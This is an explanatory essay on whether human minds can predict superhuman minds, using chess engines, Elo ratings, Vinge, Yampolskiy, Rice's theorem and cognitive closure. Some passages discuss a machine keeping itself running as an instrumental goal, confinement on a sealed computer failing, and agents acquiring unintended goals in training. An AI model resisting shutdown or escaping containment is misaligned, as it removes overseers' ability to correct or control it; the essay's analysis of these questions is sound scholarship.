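# Can human minds predict what superhuman minds would do?

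## The question and the terms it needs

Whether human minds can predict what superhuman minds would do is a question in philosophy and in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). A superhuman mind is one that performs better than any human, either in one stated domain or in nearly all domains. "Mind" here covers both a chess program and a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone at everything, and implies nothing about consciousness. Writers disagree about how much a less capable mind can know in advance about a more capable one. Some of their arguments are much older than computers, because theologians faced a similar problem with God. Chess has become the standard example because superhuman chess programs exist and anyone can play against them.

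### A club player against an engine

Suppose a club player rated 1700 is about to play Stockfish, a free chess program (an "engine"), at full strength. The player has no idea what the engine will do on move 15, but knows it will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, starts from the same contrast and extends it to machines that act in the wider world.

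The friend's question is really four questions, and the player is in a different position with each.

One concerns the engine's *actions*, meaning its moves. A few are easy to predict, such as the only legal reply to a check, but most are not. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why: anyone who knew exactly where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it.

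Another concerns *results*: who wins, and perhaps how quickly. Here the player is close to certain.

A system's *goal* is the outcome its moves are meant to achieve. The player knows that Stockfish selects moves to win because its programmers built it that way. Mind Matters (2019) makes the same observation about Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show system Watson, and AlphaZero, which plays Go. The developers could not predict which decision their system would make on a given turn, only that it would try to win.

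The last term, *limits*, means the things the engine cannot do however well it plays. Some limits come from the rules, such as the fact that no engine can force checkmate with a bare king. Others come from how a particular engine works. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the program discards more than 90% of the moves it could examine. This lets it look much further ahead along the rest, but it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a plain exhaustive search would have found sooner. So a person who could never beat Stockfish can still describe a kind of mistake it makes.

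These four are distinct but not independent. The forecast that the engine will win depends on its goal. If someone had modified the program to lose as fast as possible, the player should be about as confident that it would lose. This dependence is easy to miss in chess because nobody doubts the engine's goal. With a mind whose goals nobody wrote down, the forecast of the result is only as good as the guess about those goals.

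A *bounded prediction* is a forecast that rules out some results, goals or feats but leaves an agent's exact actions open. For example, "Stockfish will not lose to this club player" rules out every game that Stockfish loses, but does not specify which of the remaining games the two will play.

### How sure the player can be

Chess also puts a number on the forecast. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, measures playing strength in such a way that the gap between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a magazine of the American Statistical Association, sets it out, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In general a lead of $d$ points gives odds of $10^{d/400}$ to one, and turning odds into an expected score $E$ for the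 stronger player gives

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

With no gap, $E$ is 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, 400 about 0.91 and 800 about 0.99. The formula calculates an expected future result from past results without using any moves, so someone who does not know how the pieces move could use it.

Rating lists for engines often place Stockfish above 3500, according to World Chess' *stockfish chess engine*. Against a club player rated 1,800 points lower, the engine's expected score is 0.99997, which is equivalent to the human drawing one game in roughly 16,000 and losing the rest.

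That figure is less exact than it looks. World Chess itself warns that engine ratings and human tournament ratings are not directly comparable, because a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports results from a group of volunteers who test engines against one another. Stockfish 18 was rated 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, which used different starting positions and opponents. The Stockfish FAQ describes rating the engine on a human scale as almost impossible, since a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

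So the forecast is most confident where nobody can check it directly, but we can check it for somewhat smaller gaps between human players. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that players with an advantage of 700 to 900 points typically score between 98% and 100%. This fits the formula, which gives 98.3% at 700 points and 99.4% at 900. ChessBase's complaint was that the official expectation for such games was only 92%. That is the value for a gap of 400 in the rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, under which any larger gap counts as 400 for players rated below 2650. The club player can therefore be at least 98% sure of losing, and probably much surer, though the later decimals of 0.99997 deserve little trust.

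Checks of this kind test *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give.

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful, though. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who assigns a 5% probability to each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves. The observer is certain to be calibrated, since Deep Blue will play exactly one of those moves, but has learned nothing about chess. A useful forecast must also rule something out. The club player's forecast of the result is calibrated, as far as anyone can tell, and rules out nearly everything except a loss. The same player's best forecast of the engine's moves might be just as well calibrated but rule out much less. When someone claims that a superhuman mind is or is not predictable, it helps to ask which of the four objects they mean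 and how much the forecast would rule out.

### Final and instrumental goals

The word "goal" also has two senses. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps towards a final goal. The distinction is old, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made it central to the discussion of machine minds. In chess, checkmate is the final goal and winning a pawn is an instrumental one, so a strong player gives the pawn back, or gives up the queen, when that serves the final goal better. In Bostrom's everyday example, hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake, but not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of most other things a person might want.

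The same aim can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. People generally place some value on staying alive for its own sake. Bostrom argues that a machine might not value its survival this way but still have a reason to keep itself running, if its final goal lies in the future and it is more likely to reach that goal by still existing. His examples of possible final goals are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

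This matters for prediction because instrumental goals change with circumstances. If an observer sees a chess player defend a pawn for ten moves and concludes that the player cares about pawns, the observer's prediction will be wrong when sacrificing the pawn becomes a good move.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" for at least three different things, and much of the dispute turns on the differences.

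"Superhuman" can mean *better than humans in one domain*. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but is useless at almost everything else. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI for systems that far exceed people in restricted applications and fall far below them in other areas.

"Superhuman" can mean *better in nearly all domains*, which is what most writers mean by "superintelligence". Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from dealing with others to making scientific discoveries. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects, and they are much worse than one brain at some tasks, such as holding a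 conversation.

Or it can mean *perfect*, so that no improvement is possible. Perfection is ordinary in a small enough domain. An article on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, points out that a superintelligence could not beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, because the human can already play without error. Perfect play of that sort is the easiest kind to predict. The trouble comes when people call a mind perfect without saying what it is perfect at. *Unknowable perfection* is the idea of a mind so far above ours that no one can state any limit on it or make any prediction about it.

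The first two senses compare a mind with humans, and that comparison supports a forecast. The club player expects to lose because the engine is better. Calling a mind "perfect" in the unrestricted sense claims much more, and evidence that a mind is better than us, by however much, is not evidence that it is perfect.

The best chess engines show that a system can be better than any human and still be far from perfect. In September 2026 the Stockfish team announced version 19, which gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against it. Version 18 was already too strong for any human expert to measure, so anyone can now download a system that exceeds every expert in its domain.

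Forty-four points corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. A perfect version 18 could not have fallen behind its successor like that.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a superintelligence can't be far above us if it isn't perfect. LessWrong's answer is that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a flame-retardant suit is still no use inside one. The article's second example illustrates the gap fairly well. A superintelligence might not be able to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a human should not expect to know whether its estimate is too high or too low, since the superintelligence could already have considered any reason the human might think of.

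### Two opposite uses of "unknowable perfection"

Once "superhuman" has drifted into unknowable perfection, people put the idea to two uses that pull in opposite directions.

One use is to reject every prediction by saying "you cannot know what it would do." LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* gives the usual argument that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, which you are not. Because of the word "always", this shows only that we would fail to predict some things, not that we could predict nothing. The same article replies that anyone who knew a superintelligence's goals could expect it to reach them, by whatever method. Our club player can likewise predict the result of the game without predicting the moves.

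The other use is to permit any prediction. Someone suggests that a machine on a sealed computer with no network connection could not do much harm, and is told that "it would find a way." Someone suggests a different barrier and gets the same answer. This reply can be sensible. In an example on LessWrong, a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, because the real situation contains more options than the nine squares do. Here "it would find a way" means that somebody has left options out of their model, and people can look for those options and argue about them. But if no barrier of any kind would count against the reply, the person giving it is no longer making a claim about the machine's abilities and is refusing to accept that it has limits.

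Some limits on prediction apply to any mind. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives one from physics. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they change the large-scale motion. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, so no mind, however intelligent, can predict the motion past a certain horizon. A superhuman mind might be able to predict the motion up to that horizon, while humans fall well short of it.

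If we can know nothing about what a superhuman mind would do, then we do not know that it would find a way around a precaution. Yet someone can easily make both claims in one conversation, answering "it would find a way" when asked whether a precaution would hold and "you cannot know" when asked what the machine would do next. No observation could count against a position that allows both answers, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

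### The main positions

The strongest sceptics hold that we can say nothing useful about a mind far more capable than ours. This view draws on the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a "singularity" beyond which our models of the future fail. Some philosophers hold a related view, that there are concepts or truths human minds can never grasp. If they are right, a superhuman mind might act for reasons that nobody could explain to us.

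Critics reply that the sceptic has replaced "better than us" with "perfect and unknowable" and is now playing a word game. They compare it to the old puzzle of whether God could create a stone so large that God cannot lift it (University of Notre Dame lecture notes, 2009). Defenders of bounded prediction say that we can be unsure of a more capable agent's next action and still confident of the result, which Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. Bostrom goes further and argues that we may be able to foresee some of a superintelligence's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its final ones.

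## The case that a superhuman mind cannot be predicted

The best-known version of this view began with a story that an editor turned down. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, then a high-school senior and later a computer scientist and novelist, planned a story about the first man to link his mind directly to a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull, except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first tested the device. So he wrote about the chimpanzee, and John W. Campbell bought the story for the magazine *Analog*. Norman, the chimpanzee, accidentally gains access to every file the US government holds and runs away. A clever teenager could write this character because the device had given Norman the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old child.

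The amplified human was harder to write about. Vinge never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong quotes the letter from another of Vinge's collections.

Campbell had a point about fiction, because a novelist has to supply what the characters think, say and do, line by line. An author can portray a hero who is quicker than they are by spending a month on a plan that the hero thinks up in a second, but this doesn't help with a hero whose ideas the author would never have had.

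### The opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology might really do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached it in the near future. Vinge's explanation was that technology would create minds more intelligent than ours, and he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, named this school of thought the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. LessWrong defines the event horizon thesis as the claim that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in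 a way that differs in kind from the results of other technologies.

Vinge's essay distinguishes two sorts of superhuman mind. One, *weak superhumanity*, is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors, so the prisoner could spend years planning an escape in what the captors experience as a few minutes. People trying to predict such a mind mainly lack time. They could have had the same thoughts themselves, and a large team with enough time might anticipate a fair number of them.

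*Strong superhumanity* is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge illustrates this by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The example counters the objection that we could always think for longer. He adds that much speculation about superintelligence concerns only weak superhumanity.

The dog example shows that speed alone does not close every gap between minds. Whether a similar gap separates us from a superhuman mind is a different question, about *cognitive closure*, the permanent inability of a kind of mind to grasp certain concepts or truths. Even a dog that will never understand a mortgage can predict quite reliably when its owner will feed it. Hal Finney makes a similar point about insects at the start of his email debate with Hanson and colleagues (1998). He observes that butterflies successfully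 treat humans as a possible threat, and that lice and cockroaches thrive among us while predicting almost nothing of what we do. So even if we were like ants to a superhuman mind, we might still predict some simple things about it. The sceptic can answer that a cockroach knows about our footsteps but not about poisoned bait, and that we too might fail to predict the behaviour that decides what happens to us.

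Vinge joined that debate and reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker position than saying the future is behind an opaque wall, since people can still partly understand something that is less understandable. Vinge said that the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted" and admitted that he had no business speculating about it, but he still ranked the most likely scenarios. The economist Robin Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

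The complaint is fair, because a claim that thin is hard to test. It is also easier to predict something without fully understanding it than Vinge's wording suggests. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, mentioned the common remark that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Passengers still expect the plane to land. But Vinge expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human, and thought earlier technological changes were a poor guide to it.

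Vinge still made forecasts about superhuman machines. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that attempts to confine one would fail, and that machines with strict built-in rules would lose out to machines without them. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear an escaped superintelligence likewise hold that nobody can predict precisely what it would do, yet tend to forecast that human civilisation would not survive it. These two beliefs are consistent, because one is about actions and the other about results. But people who hold both cannot also believe that a superhuman mind is wholly unpredictable.

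### Yampolskiy's proof

Analogies with dogs and goldfish can make a limit on prediction plausible, but they cannot establish it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives an absurdity. Line by line, it runs:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
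3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

The supposition therefore has to be false. This is the argument about copying Deep Blue's moves, extended from chess to everything.

In the proof, "the decisions" has to mean all of them, like "always" in the shorter argument for the event horizon thesis. The proof therefore shows only that a person would fail to predict at least one decision. The subtitle of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*, also includes the word "all".

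Someone who can predict a decision can make it themselves only if they can predict it fast enough. Suppose the club player sees a position a year before the engine does and spends the year working out what the engine will play. If the answer is right, the player has predicted the move. But someone who needs a year for each move cannot play like the engine in a game that lasts an afternoon.

Tools cause a deeper problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a clerk with pen and paper could carry out its steps by rote. So a clerk with a complete listing of a superintelligence's program, a record of its inputs and unlimited time could work out every decision exactly without understanding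 any of them.

If the clerk is as smart as the superintelligence, then a person with enough paper can match a superintelligence, and the definition in line 4 has to mean a person without such help. If the clerk is not as smart, line 3 is false. Either way, the proof applies only to people who predict in their own heads.

In practice that is still nearly everyone. If a program takes a billion steps in a second, a clerk working through them at one step a second would need about 32 years. Running a copy on another computer is more realistic, but the copy must receive the same inputs that the original will receive in the world, and somebody has to predict those inputs.

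The argument also fails if we replace "the decisions" with "the result", because it would then need the premise that anyone who can predict a result can bring it about. The club player's forecast of a loss is a counterexample to that premise, and the chess reply to the sceptic starts from it.

Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a smarter system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He says that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He also cites other people's predictions. Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge, expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Yampolskiy concludes that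 AI can never be 100% safe but can be safer, "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

### Smarter agents and better models

Yampolskiy's proof compares a person with a mind that is already beyond every person. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to show that prediction gets steadily harder on the way up. Its setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives rewards for what it does and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. The *value* of following a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) from a state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect:

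$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

To work out that expectation in a complicated world, the agent needs a model of what each action would lead to. More intelligent agents have better models. Predicting an agent's actions requires taking its model into account, so prediction gets harder as the model improves. According to the argument, it becomes impossible if the gap between the predictor's model and the agent's is large enough, because the worse model would have to reproduce the better one accurately. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a paradox here: intelligence is closely tied to predictive ability, so a more intelligent system uses more efficient methods of prediction, which makes it harder to predict.

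*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives two reasons to doubt that a less intelligent mind could keep up with a smarter one by being faster or using a simpler method. Training also rewards speed and simplicity, so a smarter agent is probably more efficient too, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than we are.

The reply is reasonable, but the claim that difficulty always rises with intelligence is too strong. A local can predict the route of a visitor with a good map more easily than the wrong turnings of a visitor with a bad one. A better model of the world can make an agent easier to predict until it reaches the predictor's own level. Above that level, the agent becomes harder to predict wherever its model recommends something the predictor would not have considered. A predictor whose model is worse overall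 can still be right about some parts of the world. The same essay extends its argument from actions to the agent's value function and concludes that predicting this precisely also becomes impossible, but it allows that good approximations may remain possible.

A more exact result needs no gap in intelligence at all. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can infer about its choices in another. They call the agent *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one, and *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one. They assume that the agent maximises a utility $Y$ that the observer knows, and that it correctly judges the effects of its decisions in the old environment. The observer can then rule out a decision $d^*$ if there is an alternative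 $d$ for which

$$\min_{M}\left(\mathbb{E}_M[Y \mid d] - \mathbb{E}_M[Y \mid d^*]\right) > 0$$

where the expectations are for the new environment and $M$ ranges over every model of the world that fits what the observer has seen. In words, $d$ has to beat $d^*$ by the lights of every model the agent might have.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five have a certain blood-pressure level, and among them A always works and B works half the time. Suppose a second drug gives everybody that level. The observer still cannot be sure that the AI will choose A, because the observer has never seen how the other three in five respond at that level, and the AI may have its own expectations about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the observations equally well. An AI with the first model expects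 A to work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while an AI with the second expects A to work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, and nobody specifies how, the observer can never rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. This result goes further than Yampolskiy's proof because it excludes even a bounded prediction about actions. But it would apply equally to a machine no smarter than its observer, because the limit comes from having a record of behaviour from only one setting. Watching the agent in more settings tightens the bounds, and so does knowing something about which causes it takes into account.

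### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy and others also appeal to Rice's theorem, which builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no procedure can solve this problem for every program and input. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to all *non-trivial* properties of a program's behaviour. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for any such property, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

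The proof starts by supposing that a perfect checker could tell whether any program squares its input. To find out whether some program A ever stops on an input $x$, we could write a new program T that takes a number $n$, runs A on $x$, and then returns $n^2$. T squares its input if A stops, and never returns anything if A runs forever. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether A stops, for any A and $x$. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same argument rules out a perfect checker for "never does harm". If T instead runs A on $x$ and then does something harmful, T is harmless exactly when A never stops.

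The proof of Rice's theorem does not depend on how intelligent the programs are. It rules out a perfect checker for simple behaviour, such as squaring numbers, just as firmly as one for moral behaviour. A superhuman mind would face the same limit when it tried to predict programs. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can. So Rice's theorem does not make a superhuman mind any harder to predict than other programs.

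The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to return $n \times n$ squares its input. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can determine, for every AI system, whether it meets a given standard. They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties, which yields infinitely many systems known to meet the standard. In their simplest design, a second program, the judge, inspects every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee holds for any model that always finishes its computation, however intelligent it is. But somebody has to write the judge, which requires specifying exactly which outputs are acceptable.

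A neural network that takes a fixed input of $L$ bits always stops, so in principle one can check it on all $2^L$ inputs, though this would take far too long for realistic sizes. If the same network runs in a loop as an agent, and its own output determines when the loop ends, it is no longer guaranteed to stop, so the check may never finish. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a hard limit on the number of steps.

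Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a much stronger sceptical claim about systems that rewrite their own code. He grants that one can verify a fixed, finite system at a single moment, but he proves that no algorithm can tell, in general, whether a safety property will survive the system's next rewrite. Using a second general AI to check the first does not help, because the second would need a supervisor too. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

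The conclusion is right for an algorithm that has to handle every self-modifying system, but too strong for particular systems. For example, a program could return its input plus one, and rewrite itself each night to add one more than it did the day before. Its behaviour would change daily, but it is easy to prove that it would never return a number smaller than its input.

Toy programs will not persuade a sceptic, because developers train today's AI systems instead of assembling them from proven parts, and nobody has a proof of how the resulting network will behave. This is a serious practical objection, and Rice's theorem is perhaps most useful as a warning that no all-purpose tool will remove it. But prediction would be impossible in principle only if no such proof could exist, and the fact that nobody has one does not show that.

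### How far the limit reaches

Even so, people working unaided and in the time available should not expect to predict a much more capable agent's actions step by step in a rich domain.

A forecast that no machine could get out of a sealed computer can be wrong if the forecaster has missed a way out, even though it doesn't predict any specific action. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's historical example that the people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, though both were equally human. A forecast that the machine will not send a signal faster than light does not depend on knowing every route the machine might try.

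None of these arguments proves that results or goals can't be predicted. Yampolskiy's proof assumes the final goals are known, and the main theorems of Bellot and colleagues assume the agent's utility is known. Knowing the goal matters a great deal, because Bellot and colleagues also find that if an agent picked up some other goal during training, an observer who knows nothing about how that goal relates to the intended one can infer nothing about what the agent will do in a new environment.

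## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

A chess player who fails to predict an engine's move can often understand it afterwards by playing through the later moves. If human minds are cognitively closed to some truths, we could not always understand a superhuman mind's actions in this way. It might act for a reason that it could never explain to us, just as nobody could explain a mortgage to Vinge's dog. If nothing is closed to us, such a mind differs from ours only in speed, memory and skill, and we could in principle eventually understand any of its thoughts.

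### The argument from animal minds

The usual definition of cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), which calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Because the definition concerns types of mind, one person's failure to understand something does not show that human minds are closed to it. More time or effort would not overcome closure, since the limit lies in how that type of mind forms concepts.

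McGinn argues that a monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and that we can grasp things that a monkey presumably can't, such as what an electron is. Electrons are real whether or not monkeys can grasp them. Human minds are also biological products with strengths and blind spots, and nothing guarantees that they can grasp everything real. McGinn credits this view of the mind to Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that if a mind's built-in structure limits which concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it cannot think. He added that nobody would be impressed by an armchair proof that the true science must be accessible to spiders.

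A mind might notice a problem even if the solution is closed to it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. It could see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find the answer because it could not think about anything as small as a molecule.

McGinn believes we are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, and asks how we could form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us experience but not its link to the brain. Observing the brain shows us things laid out in space, and McGinn holds that no spatial property could explain the link. Inferring hidden properties from those observations doesn't help either, because we only ever need physical properties to explain physical observations. He concludes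 that the property is quite ordinary and that we will never know what it is.

The argument depends on these being the only routes, which is hard to establish. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than an argument and fits badly with intellectual history. McGinn himself gives one example of this poor fit, John Locke's view that a true science of matter was forever beyond us because perception so tightly constrains our ideas of matter. McGinn grants that Locke now looks wrong, but his own argument about the brain relies on a similar constraint.

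Even if McGinn is right, greater intelligence would not necessarily remove the kind of closure he describes. He says in a footnote that our descendants could grow much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem would have to form its concepts in some other way, perhaps as we do with numbers. Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, gives two versions of the diagnosis, that we are not smart enough or that we are smart in the wrong way, and suggests that they may come to the same thing. The difference matters for predicting a superhuman mind, because a machine could be far smarter than us in the same wrong way and share all our blind spots.

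### Questions nobody could ask

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't answer questions about physics and has no concept of a question. He asks whether understanding reality requires other ideas, just as basic, that humans can never form.

Wolpert distinguishes thoughts that humans cannot conceive of from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells were in a particular dinosaur that lived 90 million years ago where his house now stands, but everybody understands the question. He sets aside the theorems of Gödel and Rice for the same reason, since anyone who can prove that we lack some kind of knowledge can conceive of having it.

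One of Wolpert's arguments is statistical. Every other species that has ever lived lacked the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next case will be like the earlier ones, when all $n$ earlier cases have been alike:

$$P = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With a billion species, this gives a probability of 0.999999999 that humans have the deficiency too. Wolpert calls the argument crude, but it has a more serious flaw, which is that the rule treats humans as one more draw from the same pool as other species. Wolpert himself gives good evidence that we are not. He argues that no other species has built a science like ours, because any that had would have transformed the planet as we did.

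Wolpert's argument about mathematics is more interesting. Every proof that humans have written is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so is every sentence of human language. Our ancestors developed language to talk to one another, for instance around a campfire after a hunt. Wolpert finds it suspicious that such a tool should have exactly the right form to capture all of reality. Mathematicians study infinitely long sentences, but they write about them in finite ones. He says this only lets them refer to such structures without grasping them.

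That is probably right, but pointing to something can be enough to reason about it. For example, people prove theorems about infinite sets without listing their members. Wolpert also accepts that his own essay is a finite sequence of symbols, so if he is right, his argument may be incomplete.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, thinks humans can understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, limited only by speed and memory. He uses "AGI" to mean a machine that creates explanations as people do, and he thinks no existing program can do this.

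In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch says that the laws of physics make it possible to emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as we like. He adds that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has the right program. It follows that no alien or machine can perform a kind of computation that we can't. It can only be faster or store more, and we can close both gaps with technology, as we have been doing since the invention of writing.

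In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) suggested that an alien might have no more success teaching us than we would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that the chicken doesn't have enough memory. He thought that a chimpanzee's brain is probably large enough, and that if surgeons could somehow implant the knowledge of how to learn a language, the chimpanzee would in effect be a person.

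But if chimpanzee brains are universal too, universality cannot be what separates us from chimpanzees. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch mentions that even the computer in his washing machine is universal. It lacks the right program, as Deutsch would agree, since he says that the hard part is creating the knowledge to write one. The premise that humans already run a program that can reach every explanation therefore needs its own defence.

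A commenter in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* writes that, as a kindergartener, they could have learned to carry out every operation in Boolean logic without knowing why anyone would do so or how it related to anything else. The clerk who works out a superintelligence's decisions with pen and paper is in much the same position.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) gives a separate argument for the missing premise. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can help, and if he means a difference in quality, this is just another claim that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He argues that we have no better reason to believe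 in a realm that only superhumans can explain than in the Greek gods.

The charge does not fit McGinn, who insists that the unknown property of the brain is natural and that some other kind of mind might understand it. The world could have explanations that humans can't understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That is a fair reason to expect limits, but it doesn't show where they are, and humans have come to understand a good deal about black holes. Deutsch's objection that appeals to closure are arbitrary is stronger, because anyone can use closure to excuse any failure of explanation, and no evidence would count against them.

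Harris also pressed Deutsch on machines that, much like Vinge's imagined prisoner, are no smarter than the people around them but think a million times faster. Deutsch answered that people would have brain implants based on the same technology before machines could pull so far ahead. Harris asked what would happen if the implants proved harder to build than the machines, which Deutsch thought implausible but did not rule out. So even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand in principle, his argument is little help to someone who has to deal with such a machine next week.

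Deutsch's view is no more encouraging about prediction. He holds that there is no way to prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. The growth of knowledge is unpredictable even among minds of equal ability. In his conversation with Pinker, he points out that nobody in 1900 would have said that generating electricity in 2000 would require knowledge of the uranium atom's properties. Yet the physicists of 1900 had human minds and could have understood the explanation.

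### Forming, finding and following

People in this dispute often conflate three different failures. Wolpert's paramecium cannot form the concept of a question. A physicist in 1900 who failed to think of nuclear power had, or could have acquired, every concept the answer required, but had not found the theory. McGinn compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, who cannot follow a theory that someone else has already found.

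Failing to find a theory would matter least if a superhuman mind were willing to explain itself, since it could find one for us. Deutsch argues mainly about whether we could follow the explanation, and his argument is good for anything we can break into steps small enough to check. But we may check every step and still not understand the whole. Computers have worked out chess endings in which one side can force checkmate only after more than 500 perfect moves. A person can verify that each move is legal and preserves the win, yet have no idea what most of the moves are for.

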